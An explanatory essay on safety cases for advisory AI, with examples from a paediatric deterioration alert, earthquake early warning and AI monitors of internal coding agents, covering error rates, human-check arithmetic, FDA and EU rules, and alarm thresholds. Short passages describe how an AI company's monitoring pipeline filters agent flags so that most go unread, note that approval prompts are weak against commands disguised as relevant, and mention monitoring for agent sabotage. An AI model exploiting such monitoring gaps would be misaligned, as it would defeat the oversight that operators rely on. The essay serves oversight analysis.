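# Safety cases for AI that only warns or advises people

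## What is an advisory AI, and what is a safety case?

An advisory AI is an AI system that only warns or advises a person, who then decides what to do. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse. Public agencies and phone companies run automated earthquake warnings, and AI developers use models to flag suspicious behaviour by other models. These systems can still lead to harm, because people act on wrong warnings, ignore right ones, and relax when no warning comes.

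A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice developed for nuclear plants, military equipment and railways, which can kill people directly. An advisory AI affects the world only through the decisions of the people it warns or advises, so its safety case has to deal largely with those people.

### Three advisory systems, and where advice stops

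At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, software called P-WIN estimates the risk that each child in intensive care will soon have a crisis, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned breathing tube. It updates the estimate every half hour using 550 items from the electronic record, mostly drugs, laboratory results and bedside measurements, and issues an alert when the risk passes a fixed level. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-day silent trial in which the software assessed patients in real time but nobody treating them saw its alerts. Hospitals have good reason to want such a tool. According to UK data cited in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, 23% of the serious in-hospital events that end in sudden death are due to a failure to recognise deterioration or respond to it.

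Earthquake alerts are possible because an earthquake's first waves travel almost twice as fast as the damaging ones, and telecommunications are far faster than either, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*. USGS runs ShakeAlert on this principle, and people far from the origin may get a warning before the shaking arrives. Google does something similar with the motion sensors in Android phones, and *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports alerts in 98 countries. ShakeAlert is closer to conventional signal processing than to the machine learning in P-WIN, but it belongs here because its warnings raise the same human problems.

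The third example is the AI monitor. AI companies now give much of their internal work to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. The monitor, a separate model, reads the agents' transcripts and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge the flagged activity and choose a response. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this monitoring as taking place after the agents act, with no attempt to intercept their actions.

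Many software systems that people call advisory do more than advise. According to USGS's *ShakeAlert*, a few seconds of earthquake warning may be enough for people to drop, cover and hold on, and also enough to close pipeline valves. If the signal closes a valve without human involvement, the system has acted, and someone has to work out what happens when the valve closes for no reason. A program that sorts a waiting list by predicted risk also acts, though less visibly, because the patients at the bottom wait longer even though the clinician working down the list never decided to delay them.

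Software that hides cases is the hardest kind to notice. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic described how it monitored its own staff's use of its coding agent. A supervising model raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out the common kinds of false positive, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, about 50 a week went to manual review, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The supervising model advises people, but the filter determines which flags no human will read. Anthropic's pilot tests covered the supervising model but not the filter.

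Even without a filter, an AI monitor is close to this line. A nurse who gets no alert may still notice a problem when walking past the bed, but when an agent works unattended, a human may never read a transcript that the monitor doesn't flag. P-WIN has a milder version of the same problem. After each alert, it sends no more about that patient for 12 hours, to spare staff from repeats. That is sensible, but it means the designers have ruled out a second warning at hour five, even if the child gets worse.

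### From score to outcome

Between the software's calculation and any harm or benefit lie seven links, and each can break in its own way.

| Link | What can break |
|---|---|
| Score | The data arrive late or wrong, so the estimate of risk is wrong. |
| Threshold | The score falls on the wrong side of the cut-off, so a real event draws no warning or a harmless case draws one. |
| Message | The warning comes late, goes to the wrong person or never arrives. |
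| Attention | The person is busy or asleep, or has seen so many useless alerts that this one does not register. |
| Judgement | The person takes the warning in and draws the wrong conclusion from it. |
| Action | The person decides rightly but lacks the staff, equipment, authority or time to act. |
| Outcome | The action comes too late, does not work or does harm of its own. |

Failures at the early links are publicly documented. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert generated an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary analysis that attributes the error to a combination of issues, one of them involving the data from five seismometers. The message link still worked, delivering the false alert through the federal wireless alert system, a phone app and the phones'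 own operating systems.

ShakeAlert sent 51 public earthquake alerts between October 2019 and December 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*, alerts sent through the federal channel were often more than five seconds late or never arrived, while phone apps delivered theirs in under five seconds. The warning time is so short that a correct detection can be useless by the time it reaches a phone.

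The human links are harder to observe from outside, but Anthropic is unusually frank about one of them. Its coding agent asks the user for approval before running commands that aren't on the user's approved list. The company rates this check as weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all such reviews find nothing malicious and users stop being careful.

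Hospitals have long separated detecting patients at risk from bringing help to them. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes these as the two limbs of a rapid response system. A better alert improves only the detection limb.

The later links can greatly change how many children an alert helps. Suppose 100 children are heading for a crisis and the software warns about 73 of them, the same share of crises that P-WIN caught in Philadelphia. If nurses notice nine in ten warnings, judge nine in ten of those correctly, and get help to the bedside in time for nine in ten of those they judge correctly, the alert helps 53 children. These last three shares are invented, and on a real ward they would rise and fall together. On a badly staffed night each might fall to seven in ten, and the alert would then help only 25 children, even though the model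 is just as accurate.

### Hits, misses and the four rates

The first two links, score and threshold, are the ones that developers usually measure. Every case falls into one of four boxes, depending on whether the system gave a warning and whether a real event followed. Take 100 children in intensive care, five of whom will reach a crisis:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 4 hits | 29 false alarms | 33 |
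| **No warning** | 1 miss | 66 correct silences | 67 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Four rates come out of this table.

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which a real event occurs: 5 of 100, or 5%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of real events for which the system gives a warning: 4 of 5, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases for which the system gives a warning: 29 of 95, or about 31%.
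- *Positive predictive value* is the share of warnings that are correct: 4 of 33, or 12%.

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, and in this table the two differ by a factor of more than six. The developer can truthfully advertise a system that catches four crises in five, even though seven in eight of the warnings sent to the nurse's pager are false alarms.

The gap comes from the base rate. Positive predictive value follows from the other three:

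PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the same software watched a population in which one case in 1,000 was real, about one warning in 380 would be correct. AI monitors also look for rare events. Anthropic said in its February report that neither its supervising models nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it was looking for. These rates, together with the harm from each kind of error, determine where to set the threshold.

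The counts in the table are invented, but the base rate and the positive predictive value match those from Philadelphia. Tweedy and colleagues followed 1,132 admissions and counted 99 crises among 62 patients. P-WIN gave an alert between one and 24 hours before 73% of the crises, compared with 39% for the unit's existing rule-based tool and 23% for the staff's twice-daily discussions of which children were at high risk. The comparison with staff is a little unfair, because they were looking for a wider range of problems than the crises in the study.

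Those results also depend heavily on what counts as a case. P-WIN's positive predictive value was 12% when counted by admission but only 4%, or one in 25, when counted by alert, and a nurse would have to answer each alert. Sensitivity falls from 73% to 58% if only first crises count, since P-WIN alerted in the right window before the first crisis in 36 of the 62 admissions that had one. The crises it missed tended to come early, at a median of 25 hours after admission, against 151 hours for those it caught. P-WIN would therefore be less useful than the headline figure suggests to a unit that mainly wanted warning of a new patient's first crisis.

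Earthquake figures need the same care. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% true positives and 99% precision (positive predictive value) for a magnitude-6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in 2025. Google's system alerted more than 16 million users that day. But the study covers only that earthquake, so the 99% cannot reflect false alerts sent when there was no earthquake, as in Carson City.

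### Claim, argument and evidence

A widely cited definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition, which requires the case to show that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case has three parts: the claim someone wants others to accept, the evidence they have observed or tested, and the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers have developed several notations and methods for laying out the argument.

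Most of the difficulty lies in the argument. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate the claim that a test directly supports from the more useful claim that people want to draw from it. Suppose a hospital claims that an alert like P-WIN makes its intensive-care unit safer for children, and offers a silent trial as evidence. The trial supports only the narrower claim that, on this unit, the score and threshold pick out most crises in advance. Nobody treating the children saw an alert, so the trial provides no evidence about how alerts would affect staff's attention, judgement or actions. It also doesn't measure the effect on the other children on the unit, whose nurses would have had to answer false alarms.

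In Britain, the legal history of "acceptably" safe goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. Since then, operators have had a duty to reduce risk unless the money or effort required is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle is awkward to apply to an alert because the cheapest way to reduce misses is to lower the threshold, which costs the hospital almost nothing but takes up a good deal of its nurses' attention.

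Accidents drove the spread of safety cases, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which reviews six industries. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to a nuclear licensing law in 1959, revised in 1965, and with it the requirement for a safety case. The defence standard made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996. Railway regulations in 1994 followed a fatal fire at King's Cross station, a derailment at Clapham, and privatisation, which split the network among many companies. In each industry, the regulator moved from prescribing technical details to setting goals and leaving operators to show that they had met them. New British systems in all three sectors now need a safety case before approval, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins). By 2016, the body overseeing health information technology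 in England was also asking for safety cases, following the model of the defence standard.

Despite this history, it is not clear that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation built on them works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted them because spelling out one's reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. Civil aviation does not require them for aircraft and has an extremely low accident rate. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review criticised safety case work that had become a paper exercise. Sujan and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do better to use safety cases to lay out their risks than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. That seems right for advisory AI too, because much of its risk lies in links that nobody has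 measured.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, because the hazards are in the surroundings, and this affects what a safety case's claim should cover. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and looks at software only as part of a particular aircraft. By their account, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification. The failures came from incomplete safety requirements. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby warn AI developers against the equivalent mistake of drawing the system boundary around the algorithm and leaving out the people who deliver the service.

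A model that only produces warnings cannot help or hurt anyone until a person responds, so a claim about the model alone is not yet a claim about safety. Developers can easily confuse the two, because the algorithm is the only part they control. How people respond depends on local conditions that no test of the model will detect. For example, Habli and colleagues note that staff in some organisations do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI, and human oversight there is mostly a formality. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert for adult wards, which evaluated the alert together with a care pathway for high-risk patients. A hospital that installed the alert without the pathway could not rely on the study's results.

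## Is it enough that a person makes the decision?

The simplest safety argument for an advisory AI is that it cannot harm anyone by itself, because harm requires both a wrong output from the AI and a person who fails to catch it. If the AI errs in 5% of cases and an unaided clinician in 10%, both err in only 0.5%. Engineers reason the same way when they give an aircraft two engines. The argument doesn't require either the AI or the clinician to be especially good, and the clinician can do things the software cannot, such as looking at the patient or noticing that a sensor has come loose.

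The flaw is in the multiplication. A full count of wrong decisions has to include every route to one:

P(harm) = P(AI wrong) × P(person wrong given AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(person wrong given AI right)

"Harm" here means a wrong final decision, even if it doesn't hurt the patient. The formula gives 0.5% only if the clinician catches wrong advice as reliably as they would have judged the case alone, and never goes wrong when the AI is right. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because wrong advice can lead a clinician to abandon a correct view, and clinicians sometimes miss or reject good advice.

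Suppose instead that the clinician errs in 60% of cases where the AI is wrong and 4% of cases where it is right.

| | Share of cases | Clinician wrong | Wrong decisions, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |
| **AI right** | 95% | 4% | 3.8% |
| **Total** | 100% | | 6.8% |

The clinician makes fewer wrong decisions with the AI than without it, 6.8% rather than 10%, but that error rate is still nearly 14 times the 0.5% claimed in the safety case. Over 10,000 decisions, the hospital would see 680 wrong ones instead of 50. A hospital could sensibly install this system and still reject the safety case.

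More than half of the wrong decisions come from cases where the AI was right. Even with a perfect AI, the clinician would be wrong 4% of the time unless the way the clinician used it also changed.

### Cases that are hard for both

The formula comes from research on breast screening. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied software that marks suspicious features on X-ray images. A specialist, called a reader, examines the images and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The researchers began with a model close to the simple argument, in which a feature is missed only if both the software and the reader miss it. They set this model aside partly because readers might examine images differently with the software present.

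Their other reason applies even if the software has no influence on the reader at all. Some cancers are faint, and faint cancers are hard for software and people alike. Suppose a clinician and an AI judge the same cases in separate rooms, and one case in ten is hard:

| | Share of cases | AI wrong | Clinician wrong | Both wrong, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.09% |
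| **Hard** | 10% | 32% | 55% | 1.76% |
| **Total** | 100% | 5% | 10% | 1.85% |

The overall error rates are still 5% and 10%, but the person and the software both err in 1.85% of cases, nearly four times the 0.5% that multiplying the rates gives. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far the two error rates rise and fall together from case to case. If the software were good at exactly the cancers people overlook, the covariance would be negative and both would err less often than multiplying predicts. Strigini and colleagues point out that such software could be very useful even if it did much worse on most other cancers.

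These invented figures also help to explain the 60%. The AI errs mostly on hard cases, so a clinician working alone would also be wrong in 37% of the cases the AI gets wrong. Bad advice raises that to 60%. Where the AI is right, good advice lowers the clinician's errors from 8.6% to 4%. Over 10,000 cases, that means 435 fewer wrong decisions where the AI is right and 115 more where it is wrong. The advice therefore prevents 320 wrong decisions on balance, but some patients receive a wrong decision that they would have avoided without it.

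An example in the screening paper shows how little an average can reveal. All the patients in it have cancer, and the numbers are illustrative, though the researchers consider their orders of magnitude realistic. Overall, readers fail to recall 18.9% of the patients. Nine in ten cases are easy. In those, the software misses 7% of cancers, and its misses make little difference to the readers, who fail to recall 14% of patients when it marks the cancer and 18% when it misses it. In the difficult cases, the software misses 41% of cancers, and readers fail to recall 40% of patients when it marks the cancer and 90% when it misses it.

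If the developer cuts the software's misses tenfold in the easy cases, which are far more common, the overall figure falls only to 18.7%. If the same improvement is in the difficult cases, it falls to 17.1%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of cases. In a trial where one case in five is difficult, the original software and the same readers fail 23.5% of the patients. A hospital can't rely on a trial's figure unless it sees a similar mix, and even then its readers may change as they get used to the software. Strigini and colleagues expected that some might grow complacent and others might get better at spotting its failures.

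An assessor needs two error rates for the person: one for when the AI is right and one for when it is wrong, preferably for each main type of case. The second rate has to come from studies in which people receive wrong advice.

### Does advice only add?

Some developers argue more modestly that the AI won't leave patients worse off, without promising a particular error rate. They reason that staff carry on as before, while the AI occasionally points out something extra, and that staff can ignore a useless warning. This is sometimes true, but not in the example above, which has 115 extra wrong decisions.

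The order of work matters. A reader can study the images alone and reach a view before looking at the software's marks, or look at the images and marks together. Only the first method resembles an addition to existing practice, but the second is faster. Users of the screening software were told emphatically not to treat it as a diagnosis, and it showed its marks on low-resolution copies to discourage them from doing so. A reader might still have drifted into the faster method, perhaps without realising it. They may then spend less time on an unmarked area than they would have without the software. This is reliance on silence, which means treating the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

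Managers can also turn a tool meant to add to existing checks into a replacement for them. When Strigini and colleagues wrote, British screening programmes had a second reader check each case, and one proposal for saving money was to use less qualified readers with software. In Philadelphia, P-WIN adds to the staff's twice-daily discussions only while the unit keeps holding them. Similarly, a company that gives its agents wider permissions because an AI monitor is in place has changed the practice that the monitor was supposed to add to.

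Advice can cause problems even when people don't follow it. A nurse who answers a false alarm leaves another patient for a few minutes, and software may distract its users even after they have learned to disregard it.

Common ways of assessing decision aids may overlook decisions that the aid makes worse. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) presents a method developed to address this problem and uses it to reanalyse a study in which 50 professionals interpreted 180 mammograms both with and without computer support. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the design problem as balancing possible gains for some patients against damage to others. Average results can improve even when the aid harms some patients.

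The "only adds" argument is sound under fairly strict conditions. The person must make and record a decision before seeing the output, and the output must be able to prompt an extra check but never cancel one. The organisation must also keep its existing safeguards and provide enough staff time to deal with the warnings. A hospital can verify most of these conditions from its records and rotas. False alarms can still lead to unnecessary tests and treatment, which the safety case has to count.

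### What makes a person a safeguard

Whether a person catches a wrong output depends on four things.

| Condition | What the person needs | Example of its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to examine the case before acting | A phone warns of shaking that will arrive in seconds. |
| Independent information | Evidence that has not come through the AI | A reviewer sees only a model's summary of what an agent did. |
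| Competence | The skill to judge the case alone, and knowledge of where the AI tends to fail | A hospital hires less experienced readers because it has the software. |
| Authority | The power to refuse the advice, without punishment for using it | Staff must justify every refusal in writing, but never an acceptance. |

Skill, time and information are hard to substitute for one another. Even an excellent clinician can do little more than agree with a recommendation if she has only ten seconds, and a whole afternoon is of little use to a reviewer who has only the summary. A person's check can also be more or less independent of the software. A doctor who checks an alert against the same electronic record that the software used will catch some errors of reasoning, but will be misled by any wrong laboratory result in it. Seeing the patient in person is a better check because it doesn't rely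 on the record alone.

Authority is the easiest to grant on paper. But staff who expect blame for wrongly overriding the system, whether by dismissing an alert or rejecting a recommendation, will override it less often, even when they would be right to do so.

It isn't always a problem if the person meets none of these conditions. Someone who gets an earthquake alert usually has no time to check it and no independent information, so their judgement offers almost no protection against a false alert. But taking cover under a table unnecessarily does little harm, and a safety case for such a system should rest on that, not on human judgement. This argument doesn't work for software that recommends operations to surgeons, because performing the wrong operation can seriously harm the patient.

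### The American exemption

In the United States, Congress wrote a version of the human-check argument into law in 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act takes some software out of the definition of a medical device, and so out of device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

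1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
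4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion contains the human check. To help makers meet it, FDA recommends that they explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the output show relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data.

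FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The main change affects software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, such software failed the third criterion, so developers had to list several options even when only one made sense. FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

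Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. According to the law firm Covington, FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and only promised not to enforce it in these cases. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, calls the change "a significant departure" and concludes that software with a single recommendation can now fall outside the definition of a device. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) is closer to Covington's view. That view also fits FDA's text better, because software that gives a specific output or directive still "fails Criterion 3". This matters to developers because, under Covington's reading, the product is still legally a device, and its maker depends on a policy that FDA could reverse in its next revision. FDA made this revision without a formal comment period and did not explain how to tell when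 only one option is clinically appropriate.

FDA also moved its discussion of time-critical decisions and automation bias to the fourth criterion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. FDA counts both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt as automation bias. It argues that the bias grows when people have no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because a hurried professional is unlikely to review the basis for its advice.

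This makes the time horizon decisive. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that FDA intends to oversee. Software that analyses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to warn staff of deterioration is also such a device, and in FDA's view it fails all four criteria. By that reasoning, an alert like P-WIN is a device too.

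Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. One article is weak support, but the concern doesn't depend on it. In 2003, Strigini and colleagues were already drawing on earlier research into automation bias. FDA's argument about time is also sound on its own terms, since nobody can review an explanation they have no time to read.

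The fourth criterion for exemption concerns the software's intended purpose and the information it offers, so a product could meet it even if every clinician accepted every recommendation without reading it. FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. A hospital that cites a product's exempt status in a safety case has shown that clinicians can check its recommendations, but not how often they catch the errors.

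### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act reserves its main safety duties for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking emergency calls. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. An amendment this year, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specifies that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, even if the developer describes it as mere user assistance.

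Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system can avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the four conditions, any one of which can be enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete; it detects patterns in past decisions, and neither replaces nor influences the human assessment without proper human review; or it does preparatory work for an assessment.

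The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, state that adding a human reviewer cannot by itself make a system low-risk, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Looking up the relevant rules for an official can count as preparatory work, but recommending an outcome in a specific case cannot, because the recommendation plays a decisive role. Scoring or ranking cases does not count as a narrow procedural task either. Software that files visa documents into folders may count as one, provided that it does not rank, filter out or hide any of them.

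The condition about completed human work is a strict form of the "only adds" argument. A recital in the Act's preamble describes such a system as "only an additional layer to a human activity". Under the European Commission's narrow interpretation, a person must have finished the work and reached a result, which the AI may refine but not materially change. A warning that a patient needs urgent care would change the decision, as intended. The exemption also never applies to profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health. Few patient alerts could both meet the condition and avoid profiling.

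The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. This year's amendments kept the registration requirement but simplified the paperwork, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

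American law lets some software avoid regulation because a professional can check it. The European Commission treats the human check as a requirement for high-risk systems. The European approach is the better model for a safety case because it gives the developer a requirement to show it has met.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. These requirements cover part of competence and authority, but the article doesn't expressly require enough time or information independent of the AI. It comes closest to requiring independence for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people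 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Those two people can still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

These duties do not apply yet. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and, as Lewis Silkin reports, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

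When the AI Act's oversight requirements do apply, regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can use the manual to warn against over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists awareness of automation bias among the requirements for effective oversight. A training certificate can easily document awareness, but the formula needs an error rate. A hospital could measure one by mixing recommendations known to be wrong into a realistic exercise and counting how many its staff accept.

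## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Whoever sets the threshold decides which errors staff and patients will face more often. Lowering it catches some events that would have been missed but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Unless the software separates real events from harmless cases perfectly, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so the choice depends on how bad each kind is.

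### The cost rule

Suppose the software puts the probability of a real event at p, and staff act on every warning. If the software warns, there is a 1 − p chance of a false alarm, which costs C_false. If it stays silent, there is a chance p of a miss, which costs C_miss. On average, warning is the better choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

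The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the software should warn when the event is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Warnings right at that threshold are false about 50 times for every time they are right, but sending them is still correct. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't prove that a hospital has set its threshold too low.

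### What the costs include and who bears them

| Cost | What it includes | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| **C_miss** | The harm that a timely warning would have prevented | The patient with the condition, and the staff who later treat a sicker patient |
| **C_false** | Time spent answering, unnecessary tests and drugs, delayed care elsewhere, and some loss of attention to the next alert | Nurses, patients without the condition, and other patients on the ward |

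C_miss counts only the harm that treatment would have prevented, so it depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk is at least 10%, because at that risk it prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, as many as it harms. If the drug worked twice as well, the threshold would fall to 5%.

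By the same logic, a ward that responds slowly gains less from each warning and should set a higher threshold. The arithmetic is right, but if a safety case uses a low C_miss for this reason, the low value reflects a staffing problem.

Missed cases and false alarms also harm different people. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe a silent trial of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. They warn that a threshold favouring sensitivity may help the few patients who develop sepsis but harm the many who don't, through extra alerts and overtreatment.

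Researchers can measure how long a false alarm takes to answer and how often unnecessary antibiotics cause harm, but not how many hours and side effects are worth accepting to prevent one death. Vickers and colleagues call this a preference and expect it to vary. A patient with young children may want a biopsy even at a low risk of cancer, while a doctor treating an older patient may doubt that early detection would help. An alert on a ward usually applies one threshold to everyone, so whoever sets it makes this choice for all the patients.

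The hospital often sets the threshold. Epic Systems, the American health-records company whose sepsis alert Dutta and colleagues tested, told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses its own threshold score. One hospital, described by the journalist Amy Carpenter Aquino, set it at 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. A safety case should state the relative weight given to missed cases and false alarms in setting the threshold, who chose that weighting and why, and whether the nurses and patients affected had any say.

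A hospital can also adopt a ratio without noticing. One common statistical method picks the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate, known as the Youden index. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, class the index as a measure of accuracy rather than usefulness. But choosing a threshold this way is the same as minimising total harm with the ratio set to the number of harmless cases per real one. In the trial by Dutta and colleagues, 2.9% of hospital visits involved sepsis, so the method would treat a missed case as 33 times as bad as a false alarm. If sepsis were twice as common there, the ratio would roughly halve, although missing a case would be no less harmful to the patient.

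### Comparing two thresholds

Suppose a hospital tests two thresholds on 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real events. It decides that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, so each false alarm counts as one unit of harm and each miss as 50.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Hits** | 80 | 60 |
| **Misses** | 20 | 40 |
| **False alarms** | 990 | 297 |
| **Total cost** | 20 × 50 + 990 = 1,990 | 40 × 50 + 297 = 2,297 |

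The low threshold is better, even though only 7% of its warnings are correct, compared with 17% at the high one. Moving from high to low adds 20 hits and 693 false alarms, or about 35 false alarms for each extra hit. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is worse than 35 false alarms. People who think a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and people who think it is 200 times as bad can therefore both accept the low threshold. Someone who puts the ratio at 20 should choose the high threshold, and a safety case needs to address their objection.

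Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned this reasoning into a measure called net benefit:

Net benefit = (hits ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × (p_t ÷ (1 − p_t))

Here n is the number of cases and p_t is the threshold probability from the cost rule. At a ratio of 50 to 1, the last fraction is 1/50. Vickers and colleagues compare this fraction to an exchange rate that converts false alarms into hits, so that one can be subtracted from the other. Over the 10,000 cases, the low threshold scores 80 − 990/50, or about 60, the same as software that catches 60 events with no false alarms. The high threshold scores about 54.

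Net benefit always ranks thresholds in the same order as total cost, but it also shows whether the alert is worth having. Never warning anyone scores zero, and warning about everyone scores 100 − 9,900/50, or −98. An alert should not be used on the ward unless it can score higher than both, however accurate it looks.

Vickers and colleagues caution against choosing the threshold at which a model's net benefit looks best. The cost ratio has to be chosen first, and the cost rule then gives the threshold directly, provided that the software's scores are true probabilities. Often they aren't. Epic's sepsis score, for example, runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. A hospital using such a score has to count hits and false alarms at several cut-offs, as in the table, and compare the cut-offs using the cost ratio it has already chosen.

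These totals count all hits equally, which slightly undervalues low thresholds because they tend to give earlier warnings. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a 2019 competition that included timing in its scoring. It rewarded models for detecting sepsis early and penalised false alarms and alarms that came late or very early.

### When staff don't act on every alert

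So far we have assumed that staff act on every alert. In reality, they act on a smaller share as alerts become more frequent. Suppose they act on 60% of alerts at the low threshold and 90% at the high one, and that ignoring a correct alert is as bad as never receiving it.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Hits** | 80 | 60 |
| **Hits acted on** | 48 | 54 |
| **Real events without a response** | 52 | 46 |
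| **False alarms** | 990 | 297 |
| **Total cost** | 52 × 50 + 990 = 3,590 | 46 × 50 + 297 = 2,597 |

The high threshold is now better however we weigh misses against false alarms, because the low threshold leaves more real events without a response and also produces more false alarms. A hospital that lowers its threshold to avoid misses could end up helping fewer patients.

The figures are invented, but 60% is plausible. A doctor at one hospital that uses Epic's tool told CAP Today that staff responded to "50 to 60 percent" of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes.

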